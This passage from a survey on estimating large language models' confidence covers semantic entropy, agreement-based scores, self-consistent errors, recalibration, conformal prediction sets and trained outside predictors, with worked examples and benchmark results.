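A user who doesn't trust a model's stated confidence can ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. The answers should vary more when the model is guessing than when it has learned the correct answer. Bhattacharjya, Ganesan and colleagues (2025) point out in *SIMBA UQ* that such methods assume an answer that differs from the others is more likely to be wrong. Some researchers call this assumption the consistency hypothesis.

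### From repeated answers to a score

The best-known method is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe in three steps. The user first draws several answers, typically ten at temperature 1. A second, often smaller model then groups them by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other, as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" do. The judge also sees the question, since the bare word "Paris" only makes a claim as a reply to something. The last step is to compute the entropy of the groups. If group $k$ holds a share $p_k$ of the answers,

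$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. Then $H = 0.6 \times 0.51 + 0.3 \times 1.20 + 0.1 \times 2.30 \approx 0.90$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If all ten answers mean the same thing, $H$ is 0, whether they are right or wrong.

Entropy is one of several ways to summarise the groups. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) describes two others, the number of groups and Deg, which is the average disagreement over all pairs of answers. When every pair either matches or doesn't, Deg is the chance that two answers picked at random (with replacement) differ in meaning.

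| Sizes of the groups | Entropy | Deg | Share of the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.6 |
| ten groups of 1 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The order of the two middle rows depends on the measure. The 6-3-1 split is more uncertain than the even split by entropy, but its most common answer also has more support. Lin, Trivedi and Sun use "uncertainty" for measures like entropy, which apply to the question, and "confidence" for measures like support, which apply to one answer. They found that confidence better predicts whether a particular answer is right.

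The grouping step can also go wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1 October 1998" and sometimes as "1998". The judge counted these as different meanings, so the entropy was high even though the answers were consistent. A judge could also group answers that have different meanings. For example, the cancer drug sotorasib targets a protein called KRAS G12C, and an answer that names KRAS G12D is wrong but differs by only one letter.

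### With and without token probabilities

The two versions of semantic entropy need different access to the model. The original version adds up the probabilities the model gave to the sampled answers in each group, then rescales the totals so that they sum to 1. An answer with a very low probability therefore counts for less than a tenth of the total, even if it was one of ten samples. This requires grey-box access, so in 2023 Lin, Trivedi and Sun ruled the method out for black-box models. The "discrete" version, which Farquhar and colleagues introduced because GPT-4 did not return probabilities at the time, counts the answers in each group, as in the example above.

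Farquhar and colleagues compared the two versions on five sets of questions, covering trivia, biology, search queries and simple mathematics, with six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The version with token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.790, and they report that the discrete version, which doesn't use token probabilities, did about as well.

The other methods tested did considerably worse. Entropy over exact wordings, without grouping, scored 0.691, P(True) with solved examples in the prompt scored 0.698, and a probe on the model's final hidden state scored 0.687. The probe was simple and used only one vector, so its score is weak evidence about how well better probes would do.

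For longer texts, the same paper split 21 GPT-4 biographies into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The discrete version detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It also beat a form of P(True) adapted to long texts, except when the user would discard more than a fifth of the claims.

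### Sampling error and cost

Ten draws give only a rough estimate of how often a model gives a particular answer. If the true frequency is 0.6, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/10} \approx 0.15$, so a measured frequency of 0.45 or 0.75 would not be unusual. Reducing the error to 0.05 takes about 96 draws, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws.

The measured entropy also tends to be too low, because rare answers often don't appear in the sample. An answer with a probability of 0.1 is missing from ten draws about 35% of the time, and the problem gets worse with fewer draws. A model that answers "Canberra" 80% of the time will do so in all of five draws about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). The measured entropy is then 0, the same as for an answer the model would give 999 times in 1,000. With five answers, only seven combinations of group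 sizes are possible, so the discrete score has at most seven values.

Ten samples cost about ten times as much as one answer, and with a reasoning model the user also pays for ten sets of hidden reasoning. Grouping the answers adds more calls. Farquhar and colleagues compare each new answer with one member of each existing group. Ten answers require 9 comparisons if they all agree and 45 if none do, and each comparison may need a check in both directions. A small model trained to detect entailment can do this with little compute, but Farquhar and colleagues preferred GPT-3.5 because its judgements agreed well with people's.

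### A comparison of 24 methods

Wang and Zhang ran the broadest recent comparison of such methods under a realistic limit of five samples per question. They tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini on trivia (TriviaQA), questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA), questions about a passage in a conversation (CoQA) and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Each test used 500 questions, with another 50 labelled questions per dataset set aside for tuning, such as converting an entropy into a score between 0 and 1. The ECE they report for a pure agreement method therefore depends partly on labels, but its AUROC does not, provided the conversion keeps the answers in the same order.

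Wang and Zhang's method needs no such conversion because the model states its confidence as a number. They had each model answer five times and state its confidence each time, then averaged the confidence over answers with the same meaning and kept the answer with the highest average. The table shows results averaged over the four models and the three open-ended datasets.

| What the model writes | ECE, one answer | ECE, five answers | AUROC, one answer | AUROC, five answers |
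|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, then a number | 0.235 | 0.121 | 0.722 | 0.808 |
| Two candidates, a number for each | 0.210 | 0.119 | 0.746 | 0.820 |
| Several candidates and "none of the above", summing to 1 | 0.141 | 0.086 | 0.771 | 0.825 |
| A phrase such as "almost certain" | 0.254 | 0.146 | 0.698 | 0.790 |

Averaging cut the ECE by roughly 40 to 50% for every format and raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.09. The rise in AUROC matters more for the dispute over access because it means the repeated answers contain information about which answers are wrong that is missing from a single stated number.

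With the reasoning prompt, averaging cut GPT-5-mini's ECE on HotpotQA from 0.118 to 0.029 but raised it on CoQA from 0.010 to 0.108. The model got about 63% of the HotpotQA questions right and about 95% of the CoQA ones. Wang and Zhang suggest that a few inconsistent answers pull the average confidence down, which helps an overconfident model and harms one whose confidence was already about right. On CoQA, the Brier score (lower is better) roughly doubled from 0.041 to 0.086, while always stating 95% confidence would have scored about 0.05. So part of the average improvement in ECE comes from a general lowering of confidence, which suits overconfident models.

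Agreement alone did less well than agreement combined with stated confidence. The best methods that used only agreement, including Deg and SelfCheckGPT, had average AUROCs of about 0.78. SelfCheckGPT checks how far the samples contradict each sentence of the answer. Semantic entropy scored 0.761, near the bottom of the group. One likely reason is that it counts two answers as either equivalent or not, while the leading methods keep the judge's degree of certainty about each pair. Methods that compared the overall similarity of answers' meanings also tended to do worse than those that checked for entailment, which would make sense if wrong answers often differ from right ones by a date or a name.

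A single response in the format with "none of the above" scored 0.771, almost as high as these methods scored with five samples. The methods did not all score the same answers, so the comparison is slightly uneven, but accuracy was similar. A user with a limited budget may do about as well with one carefully designed prompt as with five plain samples.

SteerConf had the highest average AUROC, 0.826. It asks the model for an answer and a confidence under prompts that range from very cautious to very confident, then multiplies the average confidence by two measures of stability, one for the confidence and one for the answer. Its confidence scores were much less reliable as probabilities than as a way to rank answers. On CoQA, its ECE with GPT-5-mini was 0.440. Wang and Zhang attribute GPT-5-mini's poor results with SteerConf to the model reacting too strongly to the most cautious prompt.

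Wang and Zhang varied the number of samples for Qwen3-4B and found that more samples generally improved the AUROC of the agreement methods. The AUROC of the methods based on stated confidence fluctuated without a steady gain.

### Errors that repeat

The consistency hypothesis fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Farquhar and colleagues do not aim to detect such errors, which include misconceptions learned from the training data. Their method targets "confabulations", wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning another random draw might have produced a different one. Their AUROC of 0.790 nevertheless counts errors of every kind, and they conclude from it that arbitrary errors were a large share of the total for the 2023 models they tested.

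In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how the numbers of self-consistent and inconsistent errors change with model size. They called a model's most likely answer a self-consistent error if it was wrong and all 15 sampled answers had the same meaning. Across nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

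They then tested how well several methods separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs over four models and two datasets.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
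| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition, because their entropy is near 0 and no correct answer can score lower. The other rows are more informative, because the definition does not guarantee that those methods fail. Token probabilities did little better than chance. P(True), which a black-box user can approximate, did somewhat better, so a model asked to check an answer sometimes rejects one that it would give every time. The probes did best, which supports the view that hidden states contain information about these errors that agreement cannot provide. But the probes did worse on these errors than on inconsistent ones, and Tan and colleagues doubt that a model's own hidden states are enough to detect self-consistent errors.

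The number of errors that count as self-consistent depends on the temperature, which Tan and colleagues set at 0.5. Suppose a model chooses between two one-word answers and gives the wrong one a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1. At 0.5 that probability rises to $0.8^2/(0.8^2 + 0.2^2) \approx 0.94$, and the chance that all 15 samples agree on the wrong answer rises from about 4% to about 40%. Sampling at a higher temperature would therefore have produced disagreement on some of the errors in the right-hand column, but not on those where the model puts nearly all its probability on the wrong answer.

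Wang and Zhang's results partly fit this pattern. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.81 and 0.82 for the two Qwen3 models but only 0.73 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.71 for GPT-5-mini, which make far fewer mistakes. The other two open-ended datasets show no such trend. Wang and Zhang offer a different explanation for GPT-5-mini, that it varies its wording more, which interferes with the comparison of answers.

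TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, is a more direct test. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.692 there, while T3, which has the model argue for every option before it assigns probabilities, averaged 0.858. T3 requires a list of options, but its result shows that a text-only method can detect many errors on such questions if it makes the model consider alternatives it would not have produced by itself.

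### Questions with several right answers

Sampled answers can also disagree when all of them are correct. Lin, Trivedi and Sun give the example of asking, in 2023, when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl. Both 2017 and 2018 are acceptable, because the game was played in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season. A model that gave each answer half the time would always be right, yet its entropy would be 0.69. A more extreme example is naming a prime below 208. A model that chose freely among the 46 possibilities would produce nearly as many groups as answers, and so look almost as uncertain as possible.

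Semantic entropy would rate both of these models as less reliable than one that gives the same wrong answer ten times. Recalibration can't fix this, because the ranking is wrong. A user can reduce the problem by asking about one specific answer, such as whether 113 is a prime below 208, but must first recognise that the question allows several answers.

### Changing the question

The simplest way to expose repeated errors using text alone is to reword the question. If a wrong answer depends on a particular phrase, a different phrasing may produce a different answer even when repeating the original question never does. In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang and Chen (2024) give rewording rules that a person can memorise and apply by hand, and measure confidence by how similar the answers are. They report significantly better calibration than their baseline.

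Other tests have found smaller or less consistent gains. Wang and Zhang tested SPUQ, which compares the answer to the original question with answers to four rewritten versions. Its average AUROC was 0.776, slightly below the 0.782 that Deg reached by repeating the original question. SPUQ did better than any other agreement method for GPT-5-mini, with 0.769 against 0.746 for Deg, but clearly worse than Deg for the small Qwen3-4B, with 0.767 against 0.798. This may be because rewording a question is more likely to change a weaker model's answer, even when the model can answer the original question correctly.

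Feng, Htut and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty*, have five copies of one model discuss a question. Each copy first answers a different question that requires the same knowledge. The copies then exchange answers in pairs over several rounds, and each may keep or change its answer to the original question. The score is the entropy of the final answers, with less weight given to copies that changed their answers more often. Over $R$ rounds, copy $j$ has a weight proportional to $R - r_j + 1$, where $r_j$ is the number of rounds in which it changed its answer.

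The discussion raised the overall AUROC from 0.792 to 0.833 for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 0.694 to 0.713 for Llama 3 70B, compared with semantic entropy from five repeats of the original question. Feng and colleagues call their method "more calibrated" on this basis, but AUROC does not measure calibration. The method still performed poorly on common misconceptions, with a TruthfulQA AUROC of only 0.624 for Claude and 0.592 for Llama.

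Their experiment also shows why changing the question can help. When all five copies eventually agreed on the right answer, 19% of their first answers had been wrong. The model could produce the right answer, but some versions of the question led it to a different one. Rewording alone gave mixed results. Claude answered slightly fewer questions with five rewordings than with five repeats of the original, and got slightly fewer of those right.

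Discussion can also create the false agreement it is meant to expose. Feng and colleagues tested 50 questions that the model definitely could not answer. The copies converged on "I don't know" in 54% of cases and failed to agree in 36%, and both outcomes correctly signal uncertainty. They converged on a wrong answer in the other 10%. Wang and Zhang saw a similar problem in another method, in which copies with different roles propose and then discuss answers. Copies with a minority answer tended to switch to the majority answer. Each round of discussion also adds up to five more replies, so the gain in AUROC requires considerably more computation than five independent samples.

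### Asking a different model

Different models often make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Checking a second model's answer can therefore reveal many errors that sampling the first model again would miss.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) describes an uncertainty score that uses only generated text. The method measures how much a model's answers differ from one another and how much they differ, on average, from other models' answers. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives the extra disagreement that appears only when other models are consulted. Suppose a model always says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, while three of four other models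 always say Canberra and the fourth always says Sydney. The first model's disagreement with itself is 0 and its average disagreement with the others is 0.75, so the extra disagreement is 0.75.

They tested this on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and ten tasks, from trivia to translation and summarisation. To keep the number of samples equal, they compared two answers from each of the five models with ten answers from one. The average disagreement between models separated right answers from wrong ones better than the disagreement within one model. The extra disagreement between models, beyond that within one model, was most useful when a model's own answers agreed closely, and became less useful as they varied more. Among the 5% of answers on which a model agreed with itself most, wrong answers had significantly more of this extra disagreement than right ones. This measure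 worked best on tasks with a single correct answer, such as factual questions.

Hamidieh and colleagues give every model's answers equal weight, which they justify by choosing models of similar ability. Someone using one of the strongest commercial models will have a harder time finding comparable ones. If the other models are weaker, many disagreements will come from their mistakes, which will raise the estimated uncertainty of correct answers.

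Tan and colleagues gave a second model the question and the first model's answer, then trained a probe on the second model's hidden states to predict whether the answer was right. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B's own hidden states detected its self-consistent errors on science questions with an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.874, and combining the two raised this only to 0.879. Even a Llama model with 3 billion parameters reached 0.813 by itself.

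The probe requires labelled examples and white-box access to the second model, but only the text of the first model's answer. Someone with black-box access to a commercial model could therefore assess its answers by probing an open model. In this test, the hidden states of a larger outside model predicted whether an answer was correct better than those of the model that wrote it. This advantage may shrink when the answering model is the more capable of the two. Neither probing nor comparing answers is likely to help much with a misconception that both models learned from similar training data.

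## What labelled examples add: recalibration, guarantees and outside predictors

Neither a model's stated confidence nor the agreement between its samples reliably matches the probability that its answer is right. Labelled examples of the model's answers make it possible to correct these scores, attach a guarantee to a set of answers, or train a separate predictor of whether an answer is right. Most of these methods need no access to the model beyond its text.

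### Recalibrating a score

Suppose a model answers 100 labelled questions and states a confidence of 80, 90, 95 or 100% each time. It gets 64 right, but its average confidence is 92%.

Binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy of the labelled answers in the same range. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve, $q = 1/(1 + e^{-(ac+b)})$, to the labels, where $c$ is the old confidence, $q$ is the new one, and $a$ and $b$ are the fitted parameters. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never falls as the old confidence rises. If a group with higher confidence is less accurate than the group below it, the method merges the two.

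| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Binning | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 95% | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 30 | 27 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The fitted curve here has $a \approx 10.33$ and $b \approx -8.87$. With one bin for each group, the metrics change as follows:

| Score | Average confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
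|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Binning | 0.64 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Platt scaling | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.64 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

All three methods bring the average confidence down to the model's accuracy and barely change the AUROC. Platt scaling keeps the order of the answers as long as $a$ is positive. Isotonic regression can create ties but can't reverse the order. Binning can reverse it, as it does here for the groups at 90% and 95%. That reversal is probably due to chance, because the smaller group has only 20 answers and the standard error of its accuracy is about 0.11. The two ECEs of 0 understate the error on new answers, because they were computed on the same answers that set the new values.

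These procedures work with scores from any source. *A Survey of Calibration Process for Black-Box LLMs* (2024) names consistency and self-reflection as the two main sources of black-box scores, but a token probability or the output of a probe would also work. If four values of semantic entropy had sorted the answers into the same groups, binning and isotonic regression would have returned the same probabilities. Platt scaling would not, because it also uses the distances between scores. A constant score would become 0.64 for every answer.

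The same thing happens with real scores. *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only* (Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) applied Platt scaling to GPT-3.5's token probabilities on CoQA, a set of questions about a passage. The ECE fell from 0.11 to 0.03 and the AUROC stayed at 0.70. When Hayes and colleagues applied Platt scaling to stated confidence, the ECE fell from 0.299 to 0.034 and the AUROC stayed at 0.610.

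Recalibration can fall short if the method restricts the shape of the curve it fits. In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) used temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each confidence by a single fitted number. For GPT-4.1's stated confidence, this cut the ECE from 0.322 to 0.016 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, but only from 0.325 to 0.183 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. A likely reason is that temperature scaling cannot move a confidence from above 50% to below it. If a model states 90% on questions that it gets right 30% of the time, temperature scaling can lower that confidence only as far as 50%. Platt scaling has a second parameter, so it avoids this limit.

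### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers and guarantees how often such sets contain the right one. It needs a score to work from, and many versions for language models use token probabilities. Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, replaced these with scores based mainly on how often each answer appears among repeated samples. A simple version works like this:

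1. For each of $n$ labelled questions, draw 20 answers and group them by meaning. The score of an answer is 1 minus its share of the samples, so common answers have low scores.
2. Record the score of the right answer to each question. If the right answer never appeared, its score is infinite.
3. Sort the $n$ scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold, where $\alpha$ is the error rate the user will accept.
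4. For a new question, draw 20 answers and keep every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 labelled questions and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. Suppose that score is 0.85, and a model asked several times for the capital of Australia answers "Canberra" 16 times, "Sydney" three times and "Melbourne" once. These answers score 0.20, 0.85 and 0.95, so the set contains Canberra and Sydney.

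The guarantee is

$$\Pr(\text{the set contains the right answer}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The guarantee holds because, if the new question comes from the same population as the 99 labelled ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions in the combined order (ignoring ties). It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This argument needs no assumptions about the model and holds even if the score is poor. It does require exchangeability, which means that swapping the new question with any of the labelled ones would not change the probabilities. The guarantee no longer applies under distribution shift, for example when the labelled questions are trivia and the new one concerns contract law.

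A bad score makes the sets larger. Hayes and colleagues tested the score from *API Is Enough* on hard questions, and its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.574, 0.521 and 0.497 for three open models. Sets built from such a score can still reach 90% coverage, but only by including many wrong answers. A set drawn from the model's sampled answers also can't contain an answer the model never gave. If the right answer was missing from the samples for ten or more of the 99 labelled questions, the 90th score is infinite, and only a set of every possible answer satisfies the guarantee.

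The 90% is also an average over questions. Suppose that the sets contain the right answer 97.5% of the time for the 80% of questions that are easy, and 60% of the time for the rest. Overall coverage is $0.8 \times 0.975 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.9$, so the guarantee holds even though the sets for hard questions are much less reliable. The 90% is an average over possible samples of labelled examples too. With 99 examples, the threshold's true coverage varies from sample to sample around 90%, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

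No method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual question without further assumptions. A new question usually isn't among the labelled examples, so it could be an exception to any pattern they show, and a set that allows for every exception has to include nearly every possible answer. In *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference*, Foygel Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani (2021) examined a weaker requirement for numerical predictions, that coverage hold in every group above a certain size. They proved that no method does essentially better than simply raising the overall target. To guarantee 90% in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the questions, the user must aim for 99% overall, since all the misses could fall in one group.

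A user who names a few groups in advance can run the procedure separately in each, but needs enough labelled examples for every group. Calibration can also hold overall but fail within a group. For example, 80% of all answers given 80% confidence may be correct, but a different share of those on medical questions.

### Predictors that read the question and the answer

Someone with enough labelled examples can train a second model to estimate whether the target model's answers are right, instead of recalibrating an existing score. Ulmer and colleagues built one of the first such predictors, APRICOT, using about 12,000 training questions per dataset. They collected the target model's answers, grouped the questions by similarity and measured the model's accuracy in each group. They then trained DeBERTaV3, a small language model, to read a question and its answer and predict the group's accuracy.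 This follows the approach that Lin, Hilton and Evans used for arithmetic, except that a clustering algorithm finds the question types.

The table shows APRICOT's results for GPT-3.5 and Vicuna 7B, an open model. The "constant" is the Brier score from always predicting the model's average accuracy.

| Model and dataset | Brier, constant | Brier, APRICOT | ECE, APRICOT | AUROC, APRICOT | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, stated percentage |
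|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, TriviaQA | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Vicuna, CoQA | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5, CoQA | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

APRICOT separated right answers from wrong ones better than the target model's own token probabilities in all four cases, though it barely beat the constant for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA. Ulmer and colleagues report that stated confidence sometimes had a lower ECE, but some of those figures can't be right. They report an ECE of 0.00 and a Brier score of 0.45 for Vicuna's confidence expressed in words on CoQA, but perfectly calibrated confidence can't have a Brier score above 0.25.

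Mbacke and colleagues reran APRICOT with its default settings on newer models and got AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.54, no better than chance. On science questions, its ECE for GPT-4.1 was 0.966. An error that large is possible only if the predictor gave almost every answer a confidence near 0 while the model got almost all of them right. That looks like failed training, and they say tuning would probably help. The rerun is therefore weak evidence about how much information questions and answers contain, but it shows that the method can fail badly without tuning.

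Pinocchio, the outside predictor that Hayes and colleagues trained, applies the idea to current models. They collected 32,419 responses from seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on 20 benchmarks of text and image questions. They chose benchmarks on which strong models mostly answer between 20 and 80% of questions correctly, because a predictor can't learn to recognise errors from examples that contain hardly any. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to classify each response as "correct" or "incorrect", given the question, the response and the names of the benchmark and the answering model. The probability it gives to "correct" is the confidence score. Anyone who runs Pinocchio can read that probability directly, so the method works even when the answering model returns only text.

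The AUROC was 0.862 on new questions answered by the seven models. Hayes and colleagues then tested Pinocchio on 13 other models, from eight organisations, whose responses were not in its training data. The average AUROC was 0.814, ranging from 0.783 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.863 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 0.804 for GPT-6 Astra. Transfer to unseen models depended on having weaker models in the training data. When Pinocchio was trained on responses from only the four strongest models, the average over 11 unseen models was 0.649, and adding GPT-5-mini's responses raised it to 0.778.

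The labels matter more than the size of the predictor. A 0.8-billion-parameter version of Pinocchio did as well as the large one, while GPT-5-mini, a much more capable model, had an AUROC of only 0.532 when asked to judge the responses without being trained for the task.

### Borrowing another model's uncertainty

One approach avoids training by using an open model as a proxy for a closed one. *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (2023) describes work by Shrivastava and colleagues, who gave an open model such as Llama 2 the same task and used its token probabilities to estimate the closed model's confidence. Combining these probabilities with the closed model's stated confidence gave better estimates across various tasks.

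The approach assumes that the same questions are hard for both models. Hayes and colleagues tested a related version on their harder benchmarks, drawing five answers per question from Qwen3-VL-8B. As the score, they used either the semantic entropy of these answers or their agreement with the target model's answer. Both scores had an AUROC of about 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. This may be because a small model is often wrong on questions that a strong model gets right, so its disagreement is weak evidence that the strong model is wrong. The same base model did far better after it was trained as Pinocchio, although it was then also given the target's answer and the name of the benchmark.

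### Predictors built on the model's behaviour

An outside predictor can also use scores from repeated or altered queries as its inputs. Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, ask the original question several times and then change the prompt in four ways. They translate it into French and back, reorder its sentences, repeat a sentence that contains a name, or remove common words such as "the". For each kind of change, they draw five answers, count the distinct meanings and measure the average overlap in wording. For longer responses, they also check whether one part contradicts another. A logistic regression trained on 1,000 labelled questions turns these features into a probability.

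For GPT-4 on four question-answering datasets, the trained method had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.96 and an ECE of 0.01 or 0.02. The best untrained method on each dataset, usually the average of several stated confidences, had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. The advantage was larger for Llama 2 13B on CoQA, where the trained method had an AUROC of 0.92 and the best untrained method 0.78. Using 250 labelled questions instead of 1,000 lowered the AUROC for GPT-4 by 0.02 to 0.04. The trained method did poorly on summaries written by BART, an older model, with an AUROC of 0.57 and an ECE of about 0.2.

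These high figures depend partly on how Pedapati and colleagues define a right answer. They count an answer as right if its ROUGE score, a measure of shared wording, is above 0.3 against the reference answer. A long-winded correct answer can fail this test. Long-winded answers also overlap less with one another, and the regression uses that overlap as a feature, so the predictor may be detecting wordiness as well as error. Some of the samples also come from beam search, a decoding method that commercial APIs don't normally offer.

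Mbacke and colleagues combine existing scores with the model's record on similar questions. They set aside part of the labelled data as a reference set, find the 20 questions in it that are most similar to the new one, and note which of them the model got right. A logistic regression or a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) combines this record with stated confidence and several measures of agreement among 20 samples. For GPT-4.1, the results were as follows:

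| Dataset | AUROC, stated | AUROC, best agreement score | AUROC, combined | ECE, stated | ECE, stated and temperature-scaled | ECE, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.743 | 0.645 | 0.770 | 0.069 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| Natural Questions | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.774 | 0.322 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
| SciQ | 0.895 | 0.653 | 0.911 | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| SimpleQA | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.782 | 0.325 | 0.183 | 0.040 |

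The combined predictor had the highest AUROC in 11 of 12 tests with three sizes of GPT-4.1. On most datasets its ECE was no better than with temperature-scaled confidence, as one would expect if labelled examples can correct the average for almost any score. The gain in AUROC came mainly from combining stated confidence with agreement. When Mbacke and colleagues used only stated confidence and the record on similar questions, the AUROC was on average only 0.015 higher than with stated confidence alone.

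### Asking fifty follow-up questions

Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, get their inputs by questioning the model about its answer. After each answer, they ask about 50 yes-or-no questions. Some are about the answer, such as "Are you able to explain your answer?", but many of the 40 that GPT-4 generated have nothing to do with it, such as "Do you have a personality?" For question $q_j$ after prompt $x$ and answer $a$, the input to the predictor is

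$$z_j = P(\text{yes} \mid x, a, q_j)$$

where the probability covers only "yes" and "no". They add the model's probability of "yes" when asked whether it will answer correctly, before and after it has answered, and on multiple-choice questions the probabilities of the options. A logistic regression on these numbers predicts whether the answer is right.

The main version requires grey-box access because it uses token probabilities, although the paper calls it black-box. The models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and three sizes of Llama 3) are also old by now.

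For the Llama models, Sam and colleagues compared this method with two classifiers that use more access. One reads the hidden state at the last token, and the other reads the "full logits", the scores for every token in the vocabulary. These are the AUROCs for two of the three sizes:

| Dataset | 8B: follow-ups | 8B: hidden state | 8B: full logits | 70B: follow-ups | 70B: hidden state | 70B: full logits |
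|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.948 | 0.652 | 0.563 | 0.953 | 0.712 | 0.666 |
| SQuAD | 0.949 | 0.699 | 0.684 | 0.894 | 0.707 | 0.698 |
| BoolQ | 0.840 | 0.786 | 0.781 | 0.901 | 0.865 | 0.857 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.833 | 0.891 | 0.888 | 0.964 | 0.948 | 0.942 |
| HaluEval | 0.678 | 0.605 | 0.619 | 0.600 | 0.597 | 0.603 |
| WinoGrande | 0.533 | 0.593 | 0.596 | 0.545 | 0.551 | 0.546 |
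| DHate | 0.858 | 0.978 | 0.973 | 0.790 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The follow-up questions did much better on Natural Questions and SQuAD, where the model writes an answer. On the other five datasets, where it chooses from fixed options, at least one of the two classifiers with more access outperformed them in 10 of 15 comparisons across the three sizes. The gap was largest on DHate, a test of recognising hate speech.

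The hidden-state classifier was also at a disadvantage. A hidden state in the 70-billion-parameter model has 8,192 numbers, and the training set for that model had only 1,000 examples, so a linear classifier can fit the training labels perfectly without learning anything general. The follow-up method has only about 50 inputs. It also uses the results of extra computation that the model does after answering, which the hidden-state classifier didn't have. The comparison therefore shows that 50 well-chosen numbers can be easier to learn from than thousands of raw ones, but not that the hidden states contain less information.

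The results for the commercial models were much weaker. On Natural Questions, the follow-up method had an AUROC of 0.676 for GPT-3.5 and 0.678 for GPT-4o-mini, both slightly below semantic entropy. For GPT-4o-mini, it did better on mathematics (0.732, against 0.555 for semantic entropy) and code (0.792, against 0.560).

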